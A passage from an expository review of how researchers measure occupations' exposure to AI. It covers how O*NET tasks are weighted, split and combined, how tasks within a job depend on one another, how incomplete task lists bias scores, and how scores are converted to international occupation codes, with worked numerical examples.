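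When a study applies a cut-off, these differences can determine whether it counts all of an occupation's workers or none. With a cut-off of "above 0.5", the count includes every paralegal in the country under the original list with half credit, but none if the list splits the filing of papers into three tasks. The merged list gives a score of exactly 0.5, so paralegals count as exposed under a rule of "at least 0.5", as in the 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, but not under "above 0.5", as in the work of Mouchel and colleagues.

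### The weights in use

O*NET records how often workers do a task but not how long it takes, and a weekly task might take ten minutes or a whole day. Researchers therefore cannot weight tasks directly by hours and use several substitutes instead.

Some papers still use equal weights. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) scores each occupation as the plain average of its tasks' 2023 ratings. For one analysis, it then takes the plain average of the occupations in each major group, so a small occupation affects the group's score as much as a large one. Researchers sometimes have no better option. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) gives equal weight to the tasks in ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations, because their order doesn't indicate their importance.

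Eloundou and colleagues give core tasks double weight, which creates an arbitrary cutoff. A task that 68 percent of workers call relevant can count double, but one that 66 percent call relevant cannot. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, avoid this cutoff by using the percentage itself as the weight. Tomlinson and colleagues use importance as well as relevance, but importance can be a poor guide to how much time a task takes, since a nurse may consider responding to a cardiac arrest extremely important and do it only twice a year.

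Massenkoff and McCrory had Claude estimate how much time workers spend on each task. Time is the right quantity to weight by, but these weights are only as accurate as a language model's guesses about how people in hundreds of occupations divide their day.

### Turning frequency into time

Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, estimate time shares from O*NET's own survey answers. Their data cover 12,495 tasks that enough workers had rated. Workers who do a task choose one of seven frequency categories, from yearly to hourly, and Bouquet and Sheffi assign each category a number of times per year:

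| Category | Times per year |
|---|---|
| Yearly | 1 |
| Quarterly | 4 |
| Monthly | 24 |
| Weekly | 104 |
| Daily | 260 |
| Several times a day | 780 |
| Hourly or more | 2,080 |

One way to weight a task is to estimate how often workers in the occupation do it. The estimate is the average yearly frequency among workers who do the task, multiplied by the share of workers who do it. If half the workers do a task, and half of those do it daily (counted as 260 times a year) and half weekly (counted as 104), the estimate is 0.5 × (0.5 × 260 + 0.5 × 104), or 91 times a year. Dividing by the total for all tasks in the occupation gives the task's share.

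A share of occurrences is a share of time only if all tasks take equally long, which Bouquet and Sheffi assume. For farm labour contractors, they estimate that supervising the crew happens about 471 times a year and count it as 24 percent of the work. Paying wages happens about 343 times a year and counts as 17 percent, though supervising a crew presumably takes far more of the day than paying it. The 17 percent estimate also has a standard error of 7 percentage points.

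Bouquet and Sheffi tested their method by supposing that nonroutine tasks take longer than routine ones. If they take twice as long, the original shares still explain 86 percent of the variation in the new ones. If they take five times as long, the figure falls to 56 percent. The researchers consider the method robust because task lengths are unlikely to differ more than tenfold, while frequencies range from 1 to 2,080.

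When one task takes ten times as long as another, a job's score can depend heavily on whether tasks are weighted by frequency or by time. A claims handler might update records every hour, taking 12 minutes each time, and write one two-hour report a day. Updating records would then be 2,080 of the 2,340 tasks done each year, or 89 percent, but only 96 of the 216 minutes spent on the two tasks each day, or 44 percent. If AI could speed up only the updates, the occupation would score 0.89 by frequency and 0.44 by time.

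### How concentrated jobs are

Using these shares, Bouquet and Sheffi find that most jobs centre on a few tasks. They grouped the occupations into 290 census categories, which cover about 65 percent of American labour input. The median category has 19 tasks. On average, the most common task takes up 12 percent of the work, the top three 31 percent and the top five 46 percent. If 19 tasks took equal time, any three would take up 16 percent.

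Concentrating the weight in some tasks makes their ratings much more important than the others. If a rater wrongly gives the largest task a 0 instead of a 1, the score of a typical occupation falls by about 0.12, compared with 0.05 if 19 tasks had equal weights. But this concentration depends on assuming that all tasks take equally long. If the most frequent tasks are short, workers' time is spread more evenly than the weights are, or is concentrated in different tasks.

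The shares correlate only moderately with the weights that other researchers use instead: 0.47 with importance ratings, 0.40 with relevance and 0.31 with the core and supplemental division. Bouquet and Sheffi also report that people in occupations with more concentrated work earn about 6 percent more for each standard deviation of concentration. This relationship disappears or reverses when they measure concentration with the other weights. They treat this as support for their method, but higher pay is only indirect evidence that the shares reflect how people spend their time.

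Weights also matter when researchers add up occupations. Bouquet and Sheffi applied the 2023 exposure classes to the whole economy, weighting occupations first by labour input and then by pay.

| Exposure class | Share of labour input | Share of pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 34% |
| Direct | 15% | 15% |
| Through added software | 42% | 51% |

With full credit for added software, AI could therefore affect tasks that make up 57 percent of labour but 66 percent of pay.

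### When the choice of weight matters

Different weights need not produce different scores. Dominski and colleagues found that plain averages and averages weighted by importance or frequency gave nearly identical scores for occupations. This is compatible with the weak correlations between the weights, because the effect on the score depends on something else:

weighted average − plain average = n × (covariance of weights and scores)

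The covariance is positive if tasks with more weight tend to have higher exposure, negative if they tend to have lower exposure, and zero if weight and exposure are unrelated. The paralegal's score rises from 0.625 to 0.75 because summarising and drafting take the most hours and are the most exposed. If the hours were reversed, with 10 hours of filing papers and 4 of summarising, the score would be 0.5.

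Dominski and colleagues' result therefore suggests that, in most occupations, the tasks people do most often or consider most important are about as exposed as the rest. Weighting by actual hours could still change the scores, but nobody has the data to test this for all occupations. Even a small change in score can move an occupation across a cut-off.

### When finer splitting raises or lowers exposure

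So far, every part of a split task has had the same score as the whole. But real tasks often combine work that AI can speed up with work that it cannot, and splitting such tasks can change the score even when tasks are weighted by hours.

If AI can write the construction manager's inspection report instantly, the halving test scores the hour-long task 0 when the report takes 20 minutes and 1 when it takes 35. If the task is split into a site visit and a report, and the two are weighted by time, the score is 0.33 with the 20-minute report and 0.58 with the 35-minute one. Splitting therefore raises the score when the exposed part takes less than half the time and lowers it when that part takes more.

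Dominski and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on which effect is larger in practice. In the November 2026 version of their paper, a language model split 19,281 O*NET tasks into 99,157 subtasks, about five per task, and estimated each subtask's share of the time. For tax preparers, for instance, the task of preparing returns involves gathering documents, computing taxable income, entering data, reviewing the return, talking to the client and authorising the submission. Three language models then rated each subtask on three measures:

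- A, the percentage of the time that AI could save
- B, whether AI could complete the subtask to a professional standard without a person
- C, whether a person keeps an advantage because the subtask needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or tacit expert judgement

The researchers averaged each measure over a task's subtasks, weighted by time and on a scale from 0 to 100, and combined them:

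E = (A + B + (100 − C)) / 3

When the models rated each task as a whole instead, the exposure scores were lower and less finely graded, though the ranking of tasks was similar. The question about whether AI can complete work without a person may partly explain the difference. AI can complete a tax return alone only if it can do every step, so one step that needs a person makes the answer for the whole task "no". After splitting, only that step gets a "no". With a question like this, splitting can raise the score but never lower it, if the raters are consistent.

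Researchers can combine the parts of a split task in ways other than averaging. Mouchel and colleagues label a task by its most time-consuming steps, so a short exposed step adds nothing to the score. Whether splitting raises or lowers exposure therefore depends partly on how researchers combine the parts.

Scoring subtasks instead of whole tasks seems to improve accuracy only a little. Dominski and colleagues report that subtask scores track workers' reported use of AI slightly better than whole-task scores do. But across 141 occupations, their subtask score for current AI agents has a correlation of only 0.57 with reported use, compared with 0.73 for the ζ score that Eloundou and colleagues built from whole tasks in 2023. The increase in the subtask score since before generative AI has a correlation of 0.71. The subtask score and ζ are also based on different questions, so this comparison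 doesn't isolate the effect of detail, but it shows that dividing work more finely doesn't guarantee a better prediction.

Dominski and colleagues created the subtasks once and used the same ones for every rating. This makes the ratings comparable, but it leaves open how much the scores would change if another model had divided the tasks differently.

### What broad categories hide

Merging different kinds of work into one category can also hide large differences in exposure. Gao and Huang (2026), in *The atomic structure of work*, had four language models split 1,961 of O*NET's detailed activities into 15,817 steps, about eight per activity. Software then grouped the steps by the meaning of their descriptions, without using exposure scores. Gao and Huang compared the groups on an index that combines language models' ratings of technical capability and business risk to estimate how far AI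 could automate each activity.

With seven groups, the average index was 0.05 for physical work with tools and 0.50 for planning and design, a gap of 0.45. With 15 groups, the gap between the highest and lowest averages was 0.57. Splitting groups almost inevitably widens the gap somewhat, because one part of a split group must average at least as high as the whole group and another at least as low. The split of the diagnostic analysis group is more informative. Its three parts had averages ranging from 0.03 for monitoring physical equipment to 0.60 for analysing data. The software had grouped these tasks together because their descriptions use similar words, such as "inspect", "examine" and "review".

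Gao and Huang gave each step the score of the activity it came from instead of rating it separately, so their study shows how grouping affects the results but not how rating smaller units would. They also count steps without weighting them by time. They report that about a third of the steps in an average occupation are generic ones, such as documenting or following up, but those steps may not take a third of the working day. They instructed the models to produce five to twelve steps per activity, so short and long activities contribute similar numbers of steps.

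Nestoriak and Oh (2025) show the same effect with real differences between jobs in *What Makes Work from Home Work?*. They matched task descriptions from a US Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of employers to O*NET's activities and tested which kinds of work go with permission to work from home. When they used four broad categories, "information input" had no clear relationship with remote work because the category averaged out opposite effects. When they used 37 categories, jobs that involved getting information were more likely to allow remote work, while jobs that involved monitoring processes or inspecting equipment were less likely to allow it.

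O*NET can also group a task under an unexpected activity. Nestoriak and Oh found that "Guiding, Directing, and Motivating Subordinates" ranked among the most common activities of software developers. Many of the developers' tasks matched an O*NET statement that begins "Develop or direct software system testing", which O*NET links to that activity. An exposure score built from these broad activities would therefore count some software testing as managing people.

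## When the tasks in a job depend on one another

Adding up task scores assumes that the tasks are separable, but in many jobs they are not. Imas notes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that nobody wants a cook who follows most of a recipe or a programmer whose code partly works. In several recent economic models where tasks depend on one another, two occupations with the same exposure score can fare very differently.

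### The cost of handing work back

Suppose a job has six steps of one hour each, and AI can do three of them instantly. Whenever AI passes work back to a person, that person spends half an hour checking it, no matter how many steps AI did in a row.

| Order of the steps | Human steps | Checks | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three AI steps together | 3 hours | 1 | 3.5 hours |
| Two AI steps together, one apart | 3 hours | 2 | 4 hours |
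| AI and human steps alternate | 3 hours | 3 | 4.5 hours |

All three versions of the job score 0.5, because replacing an hour's work with a half-hour check just passes the halving test. Taking the score to mean that half the work disappears gives an estimate of three hours, which is too short for every version. Subtracting half an hour for each AI step gives 4.5 hours, which is right when the steps alternate but an hour too long when the AI steps are together.

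Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, build a model of the firm around this idea. They call a run of consecutive AI steps a chain. A data scientist, for example, might define a business question, have AI find the data, run the analysis and draft a report, and then check only the report. A longer chain is more likely to fail, because AI has to get every step right, and the worker has to try again after each failure. The expected human time for a chain of n steps is

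T = t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Here t is the time it takes to instruct the AI and check its final output once, and each q is the chance that the AI gets one step right.

In one of their examples, a step takes a person 8 minutes (if we read their units as minutes), AI succeeds at it 70 percent of the time, and each attempt takes 6 minutes to check. Using AI for that step alone would take 6 / 0.7, or about 8.6 minutes, so the firm leaves it to a person. Using AI for two such steps in a row, with one check per attempt at the pair, would take 6 / (0.7 × 0.7), or about 12.2 minutes, compared with 16 by hand. The same workflow has two other steps that AI does badly. The firm uses AI for both of the better steps if they are adjacent, but uses no AI if they alternate with the bad ones.

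The model also predicts that AI can improve for a long time with little effect on a job, until one more small improvement suddenly reorganises the work. In a two-step example, where AI quality runs from 0 to 1, the firm uses no AI until quality reaches 0.5, uses it for one step until about 0.92, and then chains both steps. An exposure score based on one year's AI models doesn't show how close a job is to such a threshold.

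Demirer and colleagues tested their predictions on 872 O*NET occupations. They took exposure from the 2023 human ratings and AI use from Anthropic's records of Claude conversations. O*NET does not record the order of tasks, so they had a language model put each occupation's tasks in a plausible order.

People used Claude for an average of 1.45 tasks in a row, a longer run than when the researchers shuffled the task order at random. When the researchers compared similar tasks in different occupations, allowing for the type of work, people were 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they used it for the task immediately before. The effect was similar for the task immediately after. AI use two tasks away made no clear difference, which counts against the simpler explanation that some occupations use more AI.

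The evidence is weaker for the prediction that matters most to exposure scores, which is that among occupations with the same share of exposed tasks, those whose exposed tasks are more scattered use AI less. The researchers did not detect this difference between occupations. They did find it across 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement and order management, for which practitioners had recorded the real order of the steps. In that data, one standard deviation more scattering was associated with 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations less AI use.

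Demirer and colleagues suggest that the effect appears only where the order of tasks is measured well. That is plausible, but the business-process data are also weak, because the researchers copied the exposure and AI-use labels from the most similar O*NET task, and only 4 percent of steps ended up with an AI-use label. All these results are associations, and the Claude records show that people use AI for neighbouring tasks, not that AI does those tasks in a single run.

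### When one task affects the value of the others

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) builds on the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, which is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In that model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. Gans and Goldfarb add that a worker has a fixed amount of time and can give more of it to the remaining tasks when a machine takes over some.

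Suppose a worker has eight hours for four tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the finished product is the four qualities multiplied together. Two hours on each task gives a value of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine does one task at the same quality of 2, the worker can spend 2⅔ hours on each of the others, and the value rises to about 38. The whole gain comes from better work on the other three tasks. If the qualities were added instead, the value would rise only from 8 to 10.

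The example also shows why firms may adopt several tools at once. If a machine for one task costs 23, buying one loses money because it adds only about 22 in value. Buying two raises the value to 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 64, a gain of 48 for a cost of 46. The firm should buy two or none, but someone who studied either machine alone would conclude that it wasn't worth buying.

Tasks are complements when doing one better raises the value of the others. Gans and Goldfarb argue that exposure indices will overstate displacement in this case if they simply add up tasks. They also conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation because the remaining human tasks become more valuable.

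These conclusions depend on what the worker does with the extra time. In Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, AI frees a lawyer from reviewing documents. The lawyer may give better advice on strategy and attract more clients, but if demand doesn't grow, the firm needs fewer lawyers. The extra time also has to improve the work. A negotiator probably gets better results with more preparation, but a cashier with more time for each customer may not sell more. Workers are protected in the model only while some essential task still needs a person. Gans notes that the effect on wages becomes less predictable once full automation is credible.

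Dependence between tasks can also slow automation. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) studied how AT&T replaced telephone operators with automatic switching. Automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets, so it spread as the technology improved or service areas grew. They concluded that a single task that interacts with many others can hold up automation. A rater who asked only whether a machine could connect a call would have missed this obstacle.

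Automating one task can make the others more expensive. In Valenzuela-Stookey's *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025), a firm does not know which tasks a worker prefers and uses the mix of tasks it offers partly to find out. If the firm knows little about those preferences, automating one task can interfere with this process and raise the cost of the rest, but if it knows nearly everything, automating one task makes the others cheaper.

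### How easily a firm can split a job

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, where AI can either help a person with one task or take it over and leave the person with the other. The effect on workers depends on how much it costs the firm to separate the tasks. If the cost is low, the job is a weak bundle. AI takes over the task and the job narrows, which reduces the need for workers unless customers buy much more as the price falls. If the cost is high, the job is a strong bundle. AI improves the worker's performance, but the worker still does the whole job and keeps a larger share of the revenue.

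In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano describes three conditions that make a job hard to split:

- **Unpredictable demand.** A customer's call about a simple bug may turn out to concern a much harder problem with the account. A manager at a Chinese customer service firm said that constantly switching between AI and people would cost too much.
- **Tasks that improve one another.** A radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better than one who sees only the image.
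- **Shared responsibility for the result.** If AI drafts an audit and a person signs it, banks and regulators still need someone to hold responsible when it is wrong.

Travel agents' work included both kinds of bundle. Online booking took over searching for flights and issuing tickets, which were easy to separate from the rest of the job, and employment fell more than 60 percent from its dot-com-era peak. The agents who stayed moved towards planning complicated trips. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025.

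In an older set of exposure scores, Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94 percent chance of automation, almost as high as that of bookkeeping clerks. But the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment of accountants and auditors will grow by 5 percent by 2034, while employment of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks will fall by 6 percent. Silicon Continent attributes the difference to the accountant's job being a strong bundle, since accountants interpret tax law for particular clients and carry legal liability.

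The distinction is easier to apply after the fact than in advance. Accountants and clerks also differ in education and pay, and projected changes may not happen. O*NET doesn't rate how hard a job is to split, so researchers would have to judge bundle strength separately for each occupation before adjusting exposure scores for it. Basing those judgments on which jobs survived earlier technology would make the argument circular.

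### Whether AI takes the expert or the inexpert tasks

Two occupations can lose the same share of tasks and see opposite effects on pay and employment. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare two kinds of clerk whose work computers partly automated. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, which left accounting clerks with the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the job, and those who could earned more. For inventory clerks, scanners and software took over tracking and pricing, which had required training. The remaining work was mostly counting and stocking, which more people could do, so employment rose and pay fell.

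| Occupation | Tasks automated | Wages | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Mostly inexpert | +39% | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | Mostly expert | −13% | +175% |

To test this idea across 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson measured expertise by scoring how rare and specialised the words in each task description are (*Expertise*, 2026, lecture slides). They then matched descriptions from the 1977 Dictionary of Occupational Titles with O*NET's from 2018 to find out which tasks occupations had gained or lost. For example, proofreaders no longer had to lay the proof and the original side by side, but still had to correct errors.

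Wages rose by 18 percent for each standard deviation of additional expertise an occupation required, while employment tended to fall. The number of tasks mattered separately, and occupations that lost tasks tended to lose both pay and jobs. A simple count of exposed tasks is therefore somewhat informative, but it does not show whether expertise will rise or fall. Accounting clerks and payroll clerks earned similar wages in 1980, but if both occupations lost all their routine tasks, the average expertise of accounting clerks would rise by about two standard deviations and that of payroll clerks would fall by about two.

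Changes in expertise explain only about 4 percent of the differences in wage growth between occupations and 2 percent of those in employment growth. The vocabulary measure is also crude. It rates operating punchcard machines as much more expert than monitoring the arrival and departure of aircraft, probably because "tabulating" and "collators" are rare words.

Workers in the same occupation can also fare differently. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, grouped about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 kinds and had a language model estimate how much time workers in each occupation spend on each kind. They then inferred workers' skills from their pay and choice of job in a long-running American survey. For example, if someone has worked both as a software engineer, who codes, and as an economist, who codes and writes, their engineering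 wage reveals their coding skill, which makes it easier to infer their writing skill from their wage as an economist.

Freund and Mann used these estimates to simulate what happens when language models automate the tasks most exposed to them, mainly information processing. Everyone who stays in an affected office job spends more time on its other tasks. Workers who chose the job because they were good at processing information tend to leave and lose pay, while those who are better at coordination or dealing with customers stay and earn more. The biggest gains go to people who move into the occupation because it no longer requires a skill they lacked. Average pay in an exposed occupation can therefore rise even though many of the people who started in it lose pay.

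These model projections do not show that AI has already had these effects. The 2025 version also holds fixed the prices of what each occupation produces, while a newer version in Freund (2026) lets prices and wages adjust across the whole economy. Freund and Mann, like Autor and Thompson, assume that the tasks left to people stay together in one job. That assumption fails in the cases Garicano and colleagues call weak bundles.

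### How separability can understate automation

Much of this work suggests that exposure scores overstate the threat to jobs, but the scores can also understate it. AI systems that finish long assignments on their own need fewer handovers, and they may do steps that nobody would assign to them separately.

Another example from Demirer and colleagues has three consecutive steps, again with the units read as minutes.

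| Step | Time by hand | Time to check AI once | Chance that AI succeeds | Expected time with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

None of these steps passes the halving test, so the workflow's exposure score would be 0. A firm that decided on each step separately would use AI only for step 3 and cut the total from 39 minutes to 35.4. But if AI does all three steps in a row and a person checks only the end, the expected time is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The firm gives step 2 to AI even though a person does it better, because stopping there would take more time than the extra failures.

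This result assumes that checking the final output takes no longer after three AI steps than after one, and that the check catches mistakes from earlier steps. Someone who reads a polished report may not notice that AI used the wrong data. If the firm has to check each step, most of the saving disappears. But firms have less reason to check as AI becomes more reliable. The average run of 1.45 tasks may also be out of date, because it comes from records published in early 2025, before people gave AI the longer assignments they give it today.

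More capable AI also weakens the protection that a strong bundle gives. *May Your Job Be Messy*, by Coy, describes an autonomy threshold, below which AI assists a worker and above which it takes over. Nurses and store managers are still mostly below it, because their work combines thinking with physical and social tasks. AI crosses this threshold fastest in jobs made up of clean, verifiable tasks, according to a summary that Princeton published of a 2026 talk by Garicano. The price of those tasks then collapses unless demand, regulation or a preference for human work protects the job.

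Firms can also change which tasks they group into a job. In Demirer and colleagues' long-run model, the cost of a job is the total skill it requires multiplied by the time it takes, because the firm pays for all of a worker's skills even when the worker is using only one. Suppose one task needs a skill of 3 for one hour and the next needs a skill of 1 for two hours. Two specialists cost 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, while one person who does both tasks costs 4 × 3 = 12. But if the first specialist needs three more hours to hand the work over, two specialists cost 3 × 4 + 2 = 14, and the firm combines the tasks. If AI then cuts the handover to one hour by writing the notes, two specialists cost 8 and the firm splits the job again, even though the tasks and AI's ability to do them haven't changed.

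AI can also make jobs broader, because a job is cheaper to combine with others when AI does its most skilled steps. Demirer and colleagues therefore do not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that automation tends to split a job when anyone can use the machine through a standard interface, and to broaden it when running the machine requires knowledge that the jobholder already has.

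That second case can protect one occupation at the expense of another. A lawyer who knows the details of a lawsuit may use AI to draft the filings that a paralegal used to prepare. The lawyer's job remains a strong bundle and gains tasks, while the firm may no longer need the paralegal. Separate exposure scores for lawyers and paralegals would not capture this shift, because each score measures how AI could affect an occupation's current tasks, not which occupation will end up doing them.

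## Task lists that are incomplete, out of date or borrowed from another country

An exposure score can be wrong even when raters judge every listed task correctly. The list may leave out work people do, include work they no longer do, or describe a job as people do it in another country.

### How a gap in the list changes the score

The error from missing work depends on how much of the job is missing and on how exposed that missing part is. Let E be the hours-weighted score of the listed tasks, g the share of working time that the list leaves out, and M the exposure of the work left out. The score for the whole job is

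F = (1 − g)E + gM

so the score based on the list is off by

E − F = g(E − M)

An estimate of an occupation's exposure based on an incomplete task list is too high if the missing work is less exposed than the listed work, and too low if it is more exposed. If the two are equally exposed, even a large gap does not bias the estimate.

The hypothetical paralegal's 28 listed hours score 0.75 when weighted by time. Another 12 hours, or 30 percent of the week, are not on the list.

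| Exposure of the missing 12 hours | Score for the whole week | Error in the listed score of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.22 too high |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.07 too high |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | None |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.08 too low |

The possible scores span 0.3, which equals the share of time missing from the task list, and rating the listed tasks more carefully does not narrow that range.

Outdated entries also distort the score. Suppose the court switches to electronic filing and the paralegal stops carrying papers there. The other 24 listed hours score 0.88, but the old list still gives 0.75. If instead the court changes nothing but the firm has already handed all the drafting to AI, the remaining 20 hours score 0.65, and a forecaster using the old list would count eight hours of drafting as work AI could still take over.

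### What interviews with 132 workers added

*TaskNet* (Wang, Haupt and colleagues, 2026) measured such gaps in six occupations. An interview system collected 2,726 reports of everyday tasks from 132 workers, about 21 per person. Software standardized these reports and combined them into 202 task statements, and analysts at the O*NET Center accepted all 202. Another 318 people in the same occupations then rated how relevant and important the tasks were.

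Of the 202 task statements written from worker interviews, 79 had no counterpart in O*NET and 58 refined an existing description. The researchers also tested both the new statements and O*NET's list against job advertisements and against reports from workers whose interviews they had not used to write the statements. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* gives the results.

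| | O*NET 31.0 | TaskNet |
|---|---|---|
| Task statements for the six occupations | 118 | 202 |
| Share of the other workers' reported tasks covered | 79% | 89% |
| Share of activities in job advertisements covered | 70.2% | 72.5% |

The ten-point gain with workers probably overstates TaskNet's advantage. Its lists are 71 percent longer, so they should cover more of almost anything. The other workers probably also described their jobs through the same interview system, which would make their reports resemble TaskNet's statements in style. TaskNet leads by only 2.3 points on job advertisements, which employers write independently of both lists. The lead may be smaller there because many of the added tasks are things workers do but employers rarely advertise, such as coordinating with colleagues.

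About a quarter of O*NET's 118 entries also had no match in TaskNet. Some of those roughly 30 tasks may be obsolete, while others may be rare duties that the interviewees, who averaged 22 per occupation, did not mention. A researcher would want to delete the obsolete tasks and keep the rare ones, but the interviews alone do not show which are which.

These coverage figures show roughly how far a score could be off. Suppose all the tasks that workers report take equal time, and the ones on the list have an average score of 0.5. With 79 percent coverage, the score for the whole job could be from about 0.40 to 0.61. With 89 percent coverage, it could be from about 0.45 to 0.56. Both ranges include the 0.5 cut-off that many studies use to count exposed workers.

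When Wang and colleagues estimated exposure from their own task lists, some estimates rose and others fell, so a simple correction, such as lowering every published score by a fixed percentage, would not account for the missing work.

The study covers only six of the 923 occupations with O*NET task statements, so it gives little evidence of how large the gaps are in the others. Phil Lewis, a co-author, works at the National Center for O*NET Development and also co-wrote the review by Putka and colleagues. His involvement makes the O*NET analysts' approval less independent, though an O*NET researcher has little reason to exaggerate the gaps in O*NET. Nordqvist (2026) notes in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* that this approval does not mean the statements are now in the public database, and that the accuracy of the AI-assisted processing needs further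 checking.

### How new tasks reach O*NET

O*NET collects new data on about 200 occupations a year, so it needs between four and five years to cover all 923. A task that emerges just after an occupation is updated can therefore be missing from the list for years. O*NET gives the date of each task statement's last update and the number of workers who responded, so researchers can identify the oldest entries. Putka and colleagues acknowledge that most O*NET data change less often than job advertisements do, though software skills and job titles are important exceptions. The number of task statements grew by only 42, or 0.2 percent, between release 30.2 in February 2026 and release 31.0, but this net figure does not show how many statements O*NET replaced.

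According to EconoTimes, Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to help train AI models, says AI adoption created or reshaped five TaskNet tasks. These include designing prompts and evaluating AI systems in software engineering, and reviewing AI-generated legal material. If that is right, at least 74 of the 79 additions have some other explanation, and O*NET's lists for these occupations would be incomplete even without AI adoption.

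Such tasks can still change a score considerably. Suppose AI drafts the paralegal's filings and the paralegal spends three hours a week checking them, a task that scores 0 because the firm wants a person to be responsible for it. The listed part of the job then scores 0.57 instead of 0.75. These errors are probably largest in the occupations that adopt AI fastest, because their lists go out of date soonest.

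Entire occupations can also be missing. Cohere (2026), an AI company, observes that the data behind the debate on automation has no separate category for data workers, whose labour goes into building AI systems. Brookings' _Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs_ (2026) finds that jobs created by new technologies are hard to capture in standard sources. Ho's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) proposes a new way to track how far AI is automating AI research, a fast-changing field.

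Researchers who compare an old list with a new one also have to decide whether a task is new or just described differently. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) compares the 1977 Dictionary of Occupational Titles with the 2018 version of O*NET. The first yields 114,873 task entries for 12,374 detailed occupations, and the second 20,024 for 974. Because the wording differs throughout, the researchers matched entries by meaning and allowed one old entry to match several new ones, or the reverse. A stricter matching rule would produce more "new" tasks. TaskNet's division into 79 new and 58 refined statements depends on a similar judgement.

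### What job advertisements and employer surveys add

Job advertisements can reveal changes in an occupation between O*NET's surveys. Economists used them to reconstruct the tasks of American occupations from 1960 to 2000. They found that changes within occupations contributed at least as much to the decline of routine work as shifts of employment between occupations did. A task list left unchanged over those 40 years would have missed about half of the decline or more.

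Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, published free software that extracts tasks and skills from job advertisements. To match tasks, a small language model trained on nearly 150,000 labelled texts first picks out the sentences that describe them. The software then looks for an O*NET task statement close in meaning to each sentence. In a random sample of 100,000 advertisements, the first step found 2.05 million task sentences.

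This method can show which of O*NET's tasks employers currently ask for, and how often. It is less useful for finding missing tasks, because it either matches a sentence about a new task to a similar old statement or finds no match. A researcher looking for gaps would have to study the unmatched sentences and separate real tasks from vague phrases.

Job advertisements also mention few tasks for some occupations. *Learning Occupational Task-Shares Dynamics for the Future of Work* (2020) extracted tasks from postings for 964 occupations. For 148 of them, the postings mentioned fewer than ten different tasks, and for 39 of those, only one. The researchers suggest that there may have been few postings for these occupations, or that the jobs consist of one task. The first explanation seems much more likely, because O*NET lists about 20 tasks for a typical occupation.

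Putka and colleagues propose collecting many job advertisements for one occupation, having a language model check each for the features of a good job description, and using only those that meet an acceptable standard. They note, however, that even an advertisement that looks complete may not be based on a systematic study of the job.

The Occupational Requirements Survey, which Nestoriak and Oh used to study remote work, also gathers task descriptions independently of O*NET. Employers supply them, and have less reason to advertise the job than they would in a vacancy notice. But Nestoriak and Oh say the descriptions are not useful as collected. Matching them to O*NET's work activities made them comparable across jobs, but any kind of work that O*NET's categories omit would be lost in the matching.

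### Converting American tasks to international occupations

Only the United States uses O*NET's occupational codes for its statistics. Most other countries report employment under ISCO-08, the international classification, whose most detailed level has 436 groups. To estimate exposure abroad, researchers usually score American tasks and then convert the scores with a crosswalk, a table that matches one classification's categories to another's.

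Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño converted their delegation scores to ISCO-08 by matching O*NET's 2019 occupations to its 2010 occupations, merging those into the broader categories of the standard American classification, and matching these to ISCO-08 with an existing table. This gave them scores for 433 of the 436 ISCO-08 groups, and the other three are military. Four O*NET occupations had no 2010 equivalent, so the researchers placed them by hand. Seven leftover groups had no tasks of their own and were given those of the broader group above them.

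When one American occupation matches several international groups, some researchers divide its weight equally among them. Suppose American occupation A scores 0.8 and matches international groups 1 and 2, while occupation B scores 0.2 and matches only group 1. Group 1 gets half of A and all of B, so its score is (0.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) / 1.5, or 0.4. If 90 percent of the people in A do the work of group 2, group 1 should get only a tenth of A and score about 0.25. An equal split is a reasonable default when nobody knows the true proportions, but it can change a score as much as a disagreement between raters would.

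Coarser crosswalks lose much more detail. Espinal Maya's earlier work matched the classifications only at their broadest level, which reduced 440 Colombian occupations to nine sets of tasks. At that level, ISCO-08 puts doctors and software developers in the same group, so they receive the same score. Many international exposure studies have used such crosswalks.

The new crosswalk keeps 403 distinct sets of tasks, but employment statistics limit how much of that detail reaches the national figures. The index uses employment data at the second-broadest level of ISCO-08 for 126 of its 146 countries and at the broadest level for the other 20. In those 20 countries, a single score again covers all professionals.

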